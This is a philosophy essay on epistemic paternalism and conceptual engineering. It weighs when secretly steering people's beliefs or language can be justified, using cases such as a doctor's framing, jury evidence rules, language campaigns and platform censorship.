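Small changes to the story show that each complaint can arise without the others. Suppose the flatmate explains the whole plan and Harry says, "Fine, you choose, I can't be bothered." Harry has now consented, so he can't complain that the flatmate violated his right. But he is still no better at judging the news, and he is leaving the work to someone else. Or suppose Harry already checks his sources carefully, and the flatmate secretly filters his news feed to save him time. Harry meets the ideal and does his duty, so his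 only complaint is that the flatmate had no right to interfere.

A secret intervention could even serve the ideal. If the flatmate left out newspapers with conflicting reports of the same event, Harry might get into the habit of comparing them. Levy thinks changing the incentives in people's surroundings improves their thinking more than trying to teach them intellectual virtues directly. He may be right, but if the flatmate arranged the newspapers to change how Harry thinks, Harry could still ask why the flatmate hadn't told him.

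The duty is the most controversial of the three. Levy's critics say he makes too little of people's responsibility for their beliefs. He replies that if beliefs mostly happen to people, it is indeed hard to hold them responsible, and he regards this as an advantage of his view. Kitsik finds this hard to accept. She mentions Joe Goldberg, the main character of Caroline Kepnes's novel *You*, whose ideas about love lead him to stalk women and kill anyone who gets in the way. He absorbed these ideas uncritically from his culture, but he should have questioned them. She thinks engineers who improve people's surroundings should be careful not to treat those people as if they had no such responsibilities.

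The argument from sovereignty doesn't depend on whether Levy or Kitsik is right. If Levy is right, Harry may not be to blame for his poor choice of news, but he can still object to his flatmate controlling what he believes. If Kitsik is right that Harry is neglecting a duty, it doesn't follow that his flatmate may secretly make up for it, just as people who neglect their duty to vote don't authorise a flatmate to fill in their ballot papers.

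Campaigns to change language can also satisfy the right without achieving the ideal. Podosky, in *Can conceptual engineering actually promote social justice?*, argues that conceptual engineering can promote social justice only if it is possible to bring a population to adopt a proposal for the right reasons. Asking people's permission wouldn't guarantee that they adopt it for those reasons. A man might hear the whole case against the word "Boche" and agree to stop saying it only to avoid a row with his colleagues. The campaigners consulted him and he was free to refuse, but he gave no thought to whether Germans are cruel.

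## When benefits may justify acting without consultation

Even if a patient could reasonably object to the doctor's choice of words, a large enough benefit could still justify it. The patient might benefit by making a better decision. In other cases, the benefit might go to someone else, such as the defendant whose verdict depends on what jurors believe.

### If something will influence people anyway

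Defenders of nudging often point out that people's surroundings influence them whatever anyone does. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some dish at eye level. Kitsik considers the same argument about concepts. Words will affect how people think even if no engineer changes them, and chance or malicious people will then determine the effect, so an engineer who does nothing may only be leaving people to worse influences.

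Kitsik replies that engineers can explain how concepts affect what people notice and infer, suggest a change, and give their reasons, so they don't have to choose between steering people and doing nothing.

This reply works well against the doctor. The doctor has to use some words, but could say, "99 patients in 100 survive and one dies, and I recommend the operation." One figure has to come first, which may influence the patient slightly. That is a reason to think about the order, but it doesn't justify leaving a figure out.

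The reply is less convincing about concepts, because a word can still mislead people who know it is misleading, as "innate" may mislead biologists. An explanation lets them decide whether to support a change in the language, but it doesn't protect them much in the meantime.

The source of the existing influence also matters. Suppose a betting company has persuaded sports reporters to call gamblers' losses "spending". A campaign to get the reporters to write "losses" again would steer readers too, but it would also reduce the company's control over them. Readers would have much less reason to object to this than to campaigners replacing an ordinary word with one of their own. So if people are already under someone's influence, that can help to justify undoing the influence, but it doesn't justify every other intervention an engineer might make.

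### People who would be glad of the help

Considering every proposal to change a word takes time, and some people would rather let well-meaning engineers make the changes without asking. Kitsik accepts that this is reasonable. She responds by comparing such changes to unrequested hugs, where disappointing someone who wanted a hug seems better than violating the sovereignty of someone who didn't.

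The comparison is more persuasive given that people who don't want to be consulted can avoid most of the effort. They can ignore an article about a proposed word, or give the doctor permission by saying, "Do what you think best." People who object to being steered have no similar way to avoid it if nobody tells them about it.

However, people who ignore the article also miss any benefit the new word would have brought them. If that benefit is large and nearly everyone would ignore the article, a policy of only making offers leads to a significant loss. Whether that loss could outweigh the objectors' complaint depends on how valuable better beliefs are.

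### Bullock's dilemma

Bullock argues in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* that defenders of epistemic paternalism have no good answer to this question. They have mostly discussed when an epistemic benefit justifies interfering, without first explaining why it is a benefit.

One explanation is that true beliefs help people to live well, or are part of living well. But then epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism. Nobody thinks that "dental health paternalism" is the only justified kind, because healthy teeth matter as part of a good life and so do many other things. If accuracy matters in the same way, it will sometimes be right to make people's beliefs less accurate for the sake of their wellbeing. Bullock gives several possible examples:

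- Officials in the United States have exaggerated the dangers of drugs, suggesting for instance that marijuana creates "crazed killers". This might keep some people away from drugs.
- A doctor may relieve pain by deceiving a patient about a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient.
- Warning patients about a drug's side effects can itself bring the side effects on.
- People who think too highly of themselves may be less prone to depression and more likely to succeed, so a paternalist might have reason to encourage this bias.

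The other explanation is that epistemic goods have value apart from their effect on wellbeing. This makes epistemic paternalism distinctive, but Bullock doubts that the value is large enough to justify acting without consultation. Suppose someone secretly plays physics lectures to you while you sleep, and you wake up knowing some quantum mechanics. You have no interest in the subject, and knowing it doesn't affect your wellbeing. Bullock expects most people to think that the violation of your sovereignty outweighs the gain in knowledge. She adds that you could rightly complain even if you had wanted to learn quantum mechanics.

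The example is unfair to the paternalist in one respect. Simpson reports that Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij both think the value of a true belief depends on how interested the person is in the question. On their view, a sleeper with no interest in physics gains almost nothing, so the case can't show that epistemic goods in general are too weak to outweigh sovereignty. A fairer example would be a physics student who has struggled with quantum mechanics for months. Her gain is large, so it could more plausibly outweigh her complaint. But understanding something after months of struggle also seems to be part of a good life, so it's hard to tell whether any justification comes from the epistemic value or from her wellbeing. This gives Bullock some support, but it doesn't prove that epistemic value is weak.

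Bullock finds problems with each way a defender might combine the two kinds of value. If only epistemic gains could outweigh sovereignty, teaching someone physics might justify an intrusion that saving them from misery wouldn't. If either kind of gain could do it, the defender would have to say what to do when they conflict, as they do with placebos. And if an intervention had to provide both, the state couldn't make people wear seat belts for their own good, since wearing one doesn't improve their beliefs.

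The simplest response is to accept that epistemic paternalism is a branch of ordinary paternalism. According to Bernal and Axtell, Patrick Bondy defended a view like this in 2020, arguing that epistemic benefits matter because they lead to other goods for the person or for society. This seems right for most real cases. The doctor wants the patient to have a true belief about the operation because a good decision depends on it.

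This response also doesn't commit anyone to approving of the lies about drugs. Teenagers who find out that officials lied about marijuana may not believe them about heroin, and Bullock says there is some reason to think the lies do more harm than good. Someone who accepts her dilemma can still condemn the lies for that reason, or because lying is wrong, but can't condemn them just because they make people's beliefs less accurate.

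### Croce's reply

Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One’s Own Good*, argues that epistemic gains can sometimes outweigh sovereignty. He borrows another notion of autonomy from Feinberg, as a condition that comes in degrees. It involves the ability and opportunity to make rational choices, and it requires virtues such as reliability, self-discipline and good judgment. An intervention can therefore violate people's sovereignty and still make them more autonomous. Croce thinks this gain in autonomy can justify the intervention, even if it makes them less happy. The physics lectures remain unjustified because knowing quantum mechanics doesn't make the sleeper more autonomous.

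In Croce's main example, Sarah grew up in a small community that believes conspiracy theories about the CIA. She moves to the city, makes friends with Mary and asks her not to talk about the subject. After overhearing Sarah on the phone to her family, Mary invites her to dinner and shows her evidence against the theories, along with articles on how closed communities sustain such beliefs. Sarah may end up miserable, because she now has doubts about the people who raised her. Croce still thinks Mary was justified, since Sarah is now in a better position to choose how to live.

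But Mary gives Sarah evidence and arguments, and Sarah can see what Mary is doing and leave the table, so this isn't cognitive engineering in the relevant sense. Mary has ignored a clear request, so it may still be an example of the disrespectful persuasion that Bondy (2024) considers in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*. Even if Mary was right to argue with Sarah openly, it doesn't follow that secretly filtering Sarah's news would have been justified.

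Croce gives another example that is closer to engineering. Kate and Jerry are choosing forty applicants to interview for twenty jobs. Kate knows that Jerry is biased against women, so she gives him CVs with the personal details removed. This should improve Jerry's shortlist, but he learns nothing about his bias and will presumably be just as unfair the next time he sees a woman's name. It's hard to see how this makes him more autonomous, except perhaps temporarily. Croce notes that the applicants have a right to a fair assessment, which gives Kate a much better justification.

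Croce's account also seems to permit too much. Suppose the sleeper hears lectures on logic and statistics instead of physics and wakes up much better at judging evidence. The sleeper is now more autonomous in Croce's sense, but could complain about the secret lectures for the same reason as before. So a gain in autonomy can't be enough to justify an intervention. It may make one easier to justify if there was no way to achieve the same gain openly.

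Croce raises a doubt about his own argument. Bullock's dilemma applies only to people competent to make decisions about their own inquiries, which excludes young children. Jerry doesn't know about his bias and would probably deny it, so perhaps he isn't competent in this area either, and the dilemma doesn't apply to him. Croce is content with either conclusion. But having a bias one doesn't know about can't be enough to make someone incompetent. Nearly everyone has such biases, so adults would then have no sovereignty over their beliefs on the very questions where engineers most want to interfere.

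### Benefits to other people

If jurors make a mistake, someone else may go to prison for it. Kitsik quotes Ahlstrom-Vij's 2018 argument that any moral claim jurors have against interference "is trumped by considerations about the welfare of others". These others include the defendant and the people the defendant allegedly wronged.

This justification avoids Bullock's dilemma because it doesn't depend on how much the jurors gain from having true beliefs. But it is no longer paternalistic, just as a seat-belt law meant to protect other passengers isn't.

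Jurors also have a weaker complaint than patients do. Bernal and Axtell say that people who take on the role of juror, or of scientist in a blinded experiment, accept that others will keep some information from them. This isn't quite consent if jury service is compulsory, but someone deciding a stranger's fate can hardly insist on using whatever evidence they like. A more serious doubt is whether withholding criminal records makes verdicts more accurate. That is plausible but not well established.

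One could try to extend the argument from jurors to everyone. In 1877 Clifford argued that even a seemingly trivial false belief can do harm, because people adjust their other beliefs to fit it, interpret new evidence in light of it, and pass the results on to others. He concluded that we owe it to one another to look after our own beliefs. Kitsik considers whether it also follows that we may interfere with other people's beliefs without asking, even if we have no particular reason to think those beliefs will affect us.

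She rejects this by returning to the physics lectures. The sleeper's ignorance of quantum mechanics could conceivably harm somebody one day, but that doesn't justify playing the lectures. Almost any gap in anyone's knowledge could conceivably cause harm, so if that possibility were enough, it would justify interfering with anyone about almost anything. An engineer has to show that the particular belief matters to other people.

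The engineer need not be able to name the people who would benefit. A health department can't predict which baby will catch measles because a parent has false beliefs about vaccines, but it can estimate how many more babies will if vaccination falls by a few percent. That estimate supports doing something about those beliefs. Whether it supports doing so without consulting the parents depends on how much more an unannounced measure would achieve than an open one.

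### Two campaigns to change how people talk

Kitsik compares two imaginary campaigns to show how much depends on the details. In one, readers of Fraser's work on rape metaphors try to stop people from using such metaphors, for example when talking about football. In the other, activists try to spread Haslanger's definitions of "man" and "woman". Kitsik stresses that Haslanger didn't propose anything like this.

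| | Against rape metaphors | For revised gender terms |
|---|---|---|
| Intended improvement | Fewer false beliefs about rape | More attention to gender inequality |
| Room for reasonable disagreement | Very little | More, since some people would rather emphasise gender identity, for example |
| Benefit to others | Less suffering for victims, and perhaps better deterrence | Progress towards equality, if attention leads to action |
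| Other reasons in favour | The metaphors insult and distress victims | Kitsik mentions none |
| Methods | Articles and blog posts, informal sanctions such as unfriending people, and appeals to influencers and editors | Argument and social pressure, appeals to dictionary compilers, lobbying institutions to recommend or require the terms, and talking as if the words already had the new meanings |
| Response to objections | Kitsik doesn't describe any | The activists dismiss them as conservative backlash |

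Kitsik thinks the campaign against rape metaphors is plausibly justified, although most of the people it affects will never hear the arguments. She thinks the other activists should look for different ways to promote equality, or at least consult people more. She doesn't insist on either verdict and says that no single difference decides the matter.

The campaigns differ in both their aims and their methods, so it is hard to tell which explains Kitsik's verdicts. Swapping the methods helps separate the two. Suppose the gender activists only publish articles, use the new terms among themselves, explain them to anyone who is puzzled and answer objections. This seems fine, even though their aim is as debatable as before. Now suppose the opponents of rape metaphors get employers to ban the phrases without explanation and treat anyone who asks why as an apologist for rape. This seems considerably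 worse than Kitsik's version, although they are still right about rape. So a good deal of the difference between her verdicts comes from the methods.

The aims also matter, since a campaign that corrects a clear falsehood needs less consultation than one that promotes a debatable way of looking at the world. Kitsik finds it "very plausible" that rape metaphors sustain false beliefs about rape, but this is still an empirical question. Everyone could agree that rape is a serious injustice, and the metaphors could still have little effect on whether people believe it.

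The campaign could be justified despite this doubt because the metaphors also insult and distress victims. But, as with slurs, protecting other people from insults isn't a paternalistic aim. If this is the main justification for the campaign, we can't learn much from the example about when it is right to improve people's beliefs without consulting them.

Kitsik adds that arguments rarely change ingrained misogynous attitudes. This may be too pessimistic, since arguments tailored to the individual worked well on people who believed conspiracy theories, though those people had agreed to the conversation. Her verdict on the first campaign is still reasonable, but it depends more on the insult and the mild methods than on the prospect of better beliefs. Her verdict on the second is right about the campaign she describes, but wouldn't apply to a more open campaign for the same terms.

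### What an engineer can't easily know

Mill's worry about fallibility applies to engineers, but also to the people they would otherwise leave alone. An engineer's mistakes are worse because they are harder to catch. If a doctor gives a bad argument for an operation, the patient can point out what is wrong with it, and the doctor may learn something. A patient who just hears "99 percent survive" has no argument to correct, and the doctor may repeat the mistake with the next hundred patients.

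Knowing the truth isn't enough to justify acting without consultation either. Evidence on one question also bears on others, so Joshi concludes that a paternalist would have to be in an unusually strong position to justify withholding it, and that most aren't. Simpson argues that people's aims change as they inquire, which leads to a similar conclusion because an engineer who doesn't ask them can't easily follow the changes.

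Simpson also points out that learning more isn't always what a person needs. People have limited time and energy to divide between gathering new information and thinking through or remembering what they already know. In his chess example, an aspiring grandmaster needs a coach who knows more than she does about openings and endgames. But on a particular day she may be the better judge of whether she is ready for new material or should play through some classic games instead, so a good coach asks her.

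Simpson recommends asking because it works better, not because respect requires it. This argument is useful against people who care only about true belief and knowledge, not sovereignty, because by their own standard they should usually consult the people they want to help.

Ahlstrom-Vij also suggested that teachers might do better to tell pupils that all drugs are bad than to give an accurate account, because the necessary qualifications could confuse them. Simpson wonders how many false beliefs about marijuana, alcohol and prescription painkillers come from lessons like these. Neither offers data, and both regard the effect of such lessons as an empirical question. But a teacher who lets pupils ask questions is more likely to notice if they have come to believe that painkillers are harmless because doctors prescribe them.

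Simpson's argument has limits. Besides making an exception for trials, he accepts that consultation can fail with someone who has an appetite for misleading information, and that others can sometimes learn about people's interests without asking them. For example, a social media company may know a lot about what its users click on. But clicks show what catches people's attention, and many people would be alarmed if a company took this as a guide to what they wanted to understand.

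### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij proposed two conditions for deciding when epistemic paternalism is justified, and held that meeting both is enough:

1. **Burden of proof.** The people who want to interfere can show from the available evidence that it is "highly likely that everyone does or will benefit", compared with the relevant alternatives.
2. **Alignment.** Their non-epistemic reasons either support the interference as well or are neutral. There must be no non-epistemic reason against it.

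If "everyone" means that each person must end up better off, the burden of proof is very heavy. Accuracy prompts would fail, because they had no detectable effect on more than nine in ten of the Facebook users in the largest test. A more sensible reading is that the interference must improve each person's chances, as far as the engineer can tell. Suppose 80 out of 100 patients make the right decision after a neutral description of an operation and 85 do after a favourable one. If the hospital can't tell the patients apart, the favourable description improves each patient's chances from 80 to 85 percent, though it may still lead some patients to the wrong decision.

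The hospital would also have to show that its wording works better than giving both figures and an open recommendation. Most framing experiments compare one frame with another, so they can't show this. Even the case for withholding criminal records from jurors is incomplete without a comparison to training the jurors.

Croce thinks that requiring statistical evidence is too strict for cases that involve one person. A teacher who hasn't run a trial may still have good reason to think that a pupil will learn more geometry by solving a problem alone. Croce therefore requires only that the person who interferes has robust reasons to believe the other person will benefit, compared with the alternatives. This standard is more realistic, but it also relies more on the judgment of the person who interferes. Ahlstrom-Vij's case for paternalism starts from the fact that people overrate their own judgment,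 and teachers and doctors presumably do too.

The alignment condition is meant to avoid weighing very different things against each other. Ahlstrom-Vij imagines a government that controls the news and the schools so completely that it can remove all misleading information. This might make its citizens' beliefs much more accurate, but there are strong reasons not to give a government so much control, and it isn't clear how to weigh them against the gain in accuracy. Under the alignment condition, we only need to know that the two point in opposite directions.

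Bullock objects to the alignment condition with the case of Daphne, who worries about having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a serious inherited illness. She takes a genetic test, becomes pregnant, and decides that she no longer wants to know the result. Her doctor knows that she doesn't carry the gene, but Daphne becomes more and more anxious as the pregnancy goes on. Her wish not to know is a reason against telling her, so the condition forbids it. Bullock thinks the benefits probably outweigh this reason and that the doctor should tell her.

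A policy of telling patients like Daphne their good news might take away other patients' ability not to know. If doctors always passed on good news to patients who had asked not to hear the result, those who heard nothing would soon work out that their news was bad. But this too is a reason to be weighed against others, so it isn't a defense of the alignment condition.

Bullock's more general objection is that a person's sovereignty always gives us some reason not to interfere. If so, the alignment condition rules out all interference with competent adults for their own epistemic good. Ahlstrom-Vij could reply that sovereignty doesn't count as a reason, but then his condition would ignore the main complaint against paternalism. Bullock concludes that we have to weigh the reasons for and against interfering after all.

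We may be able to keep part of the alignment condition. On Kitsik's view, nobody can reasonably see a speaker's rounding off the time as a violation of sovereignty. There may be no reason against interfering in cases like that, and we can use the condition to identify them as cases that need no weighing. The doctor's choice of words fails the condition because the patient could reasonably complain. The doctor could still have been right, but only if the benefit was large enough to outweigh the complaint. If an open recommendation would have worked nearly as well, the benefit is only the small difference between the two.

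### Who would have the power

Goldman thought that paternalism by isolated individuals was quite different from paternalism by the state, because history gives reasons to be "very cautious about state control of information". Aird (2022), in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, argues that this creates a problem for anyone who wants to use paternalism against misinformation on a large scale. The policies in question are removing false or misleading material and denying a platform to the people who spread it. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

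1. There are pro tanto reasons to use such policies against conspiracy theories and misinformation about Covid-19.
2. Whoever uses them should be well placed to act reliably in people's best epistemic interests.
3. Only institutions such as governments and large companies have enough power to use them effectively.
4. These institutions aren't well placed to act reliably in people's best epistemic interests.
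5. Therefore, nobody can put the policies into effect.
6. Therefore, nobody can effectively combat the conspiracy theories and misinformation.

For the first premise, Aird cites studies finding that banning well-known figures such as Alex Jones from a platform greatly reduced their reach. As with demoting posts, a drop in reach doesn't by itself show that people's beliefs changed.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Aird gives two good examples: a whistleblower revealed that Facebook knew its algorithm was pushing users towards extreme views, and governments used manipulated evidence to justify the Iraq War. Aird also mentions the bus with the false claim that Britain sent £350 million a week to the European Union, but the bus belonged to the Leave campaign, and the government of the day wanted to remain. The finding that false stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted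 than true ones is evidence about Twitter's users, and only indirectly about the company. Still, the general point is sound, because a company that makes money by keeping people on its site has a standing reason to ignore their epistemic interests when those interests conflict with that aim.

The conclusions are stronger than the premises support. An institution that is badly placed to use a power shouldn't have it, but may still be able to use it. And even if nobody should remove misinformation, there are other ways to combat it, such as independent fact-checking, which Aird mentions in a note.

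Aird also suggests that the problem may be unavoidable, because conspiracy theories flourish when institutions are untrustworthy, and untrustworthy institutions shouldn't control information. If institutions were trustworthy, there would be fewer conspiracy theories and less need for the policies. This argument is overstated, since people can still distrust an institution after it has reformed, and conspiracy theories can spread from countries with bad institutions to countries with better ones.

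The more lasting worry is that a power may outlive its original purpose. In Aird's example, a government gets the power to censor misinformation during a pandemic and uses it well, but later becomes corrupt and uses it to silence journalists. Aird argues that defenders of the earlier paternalism have to take this risk into account because the power exists only because of that paternalism, even if the later censorship isn't paternalistic, since the government is no longer trying to improve anyone's beliefs. Simpson similarly argues that any apparatus for censorship will attract people who want to misuse it. According to Bernal and Axtell, Lee Basham offers historical evidence that corrupt authorities seek out crises as an opportunity to control information.

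Queloz and Bieber also worry that institutions that control concepts could manufacture consent. Suppose a ministry gets everyone to call detention without trial "protective care". If a later survey found that the public approves of protective care, that approval would be a poor check on what the ministry does, because the ministry influenced the words in which people considered the question.

*Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* takes a more favourable view of online paternalism, arguing that our freedom and autonomy demand it. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle who should be in charge. Pedro Schmechtig has also written about epistemic paternalism and "protective authority" in a non-ideal world, in a *Social Epistemology* article that appears on his TU Dresden page.

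Courts are the best counterexample to Aird's fourth premise. They are powerful institutions that withhold evidence from juries every day, with little risk that a judge will use the rules to seize power. The judge applies public rules to a single case, lawyers for both sides know what the jury isn't hearing, and a higher court can correct mistakes. A body that dealt with health misinformation could work similarly. It could have a narrow remit, publish each decision with its reasons, and let the people affected appeal. Its power could also expire when the emergency ended. These safeguards would help people outside the body discover its mistakes, even though it wouldn't consult each reader.
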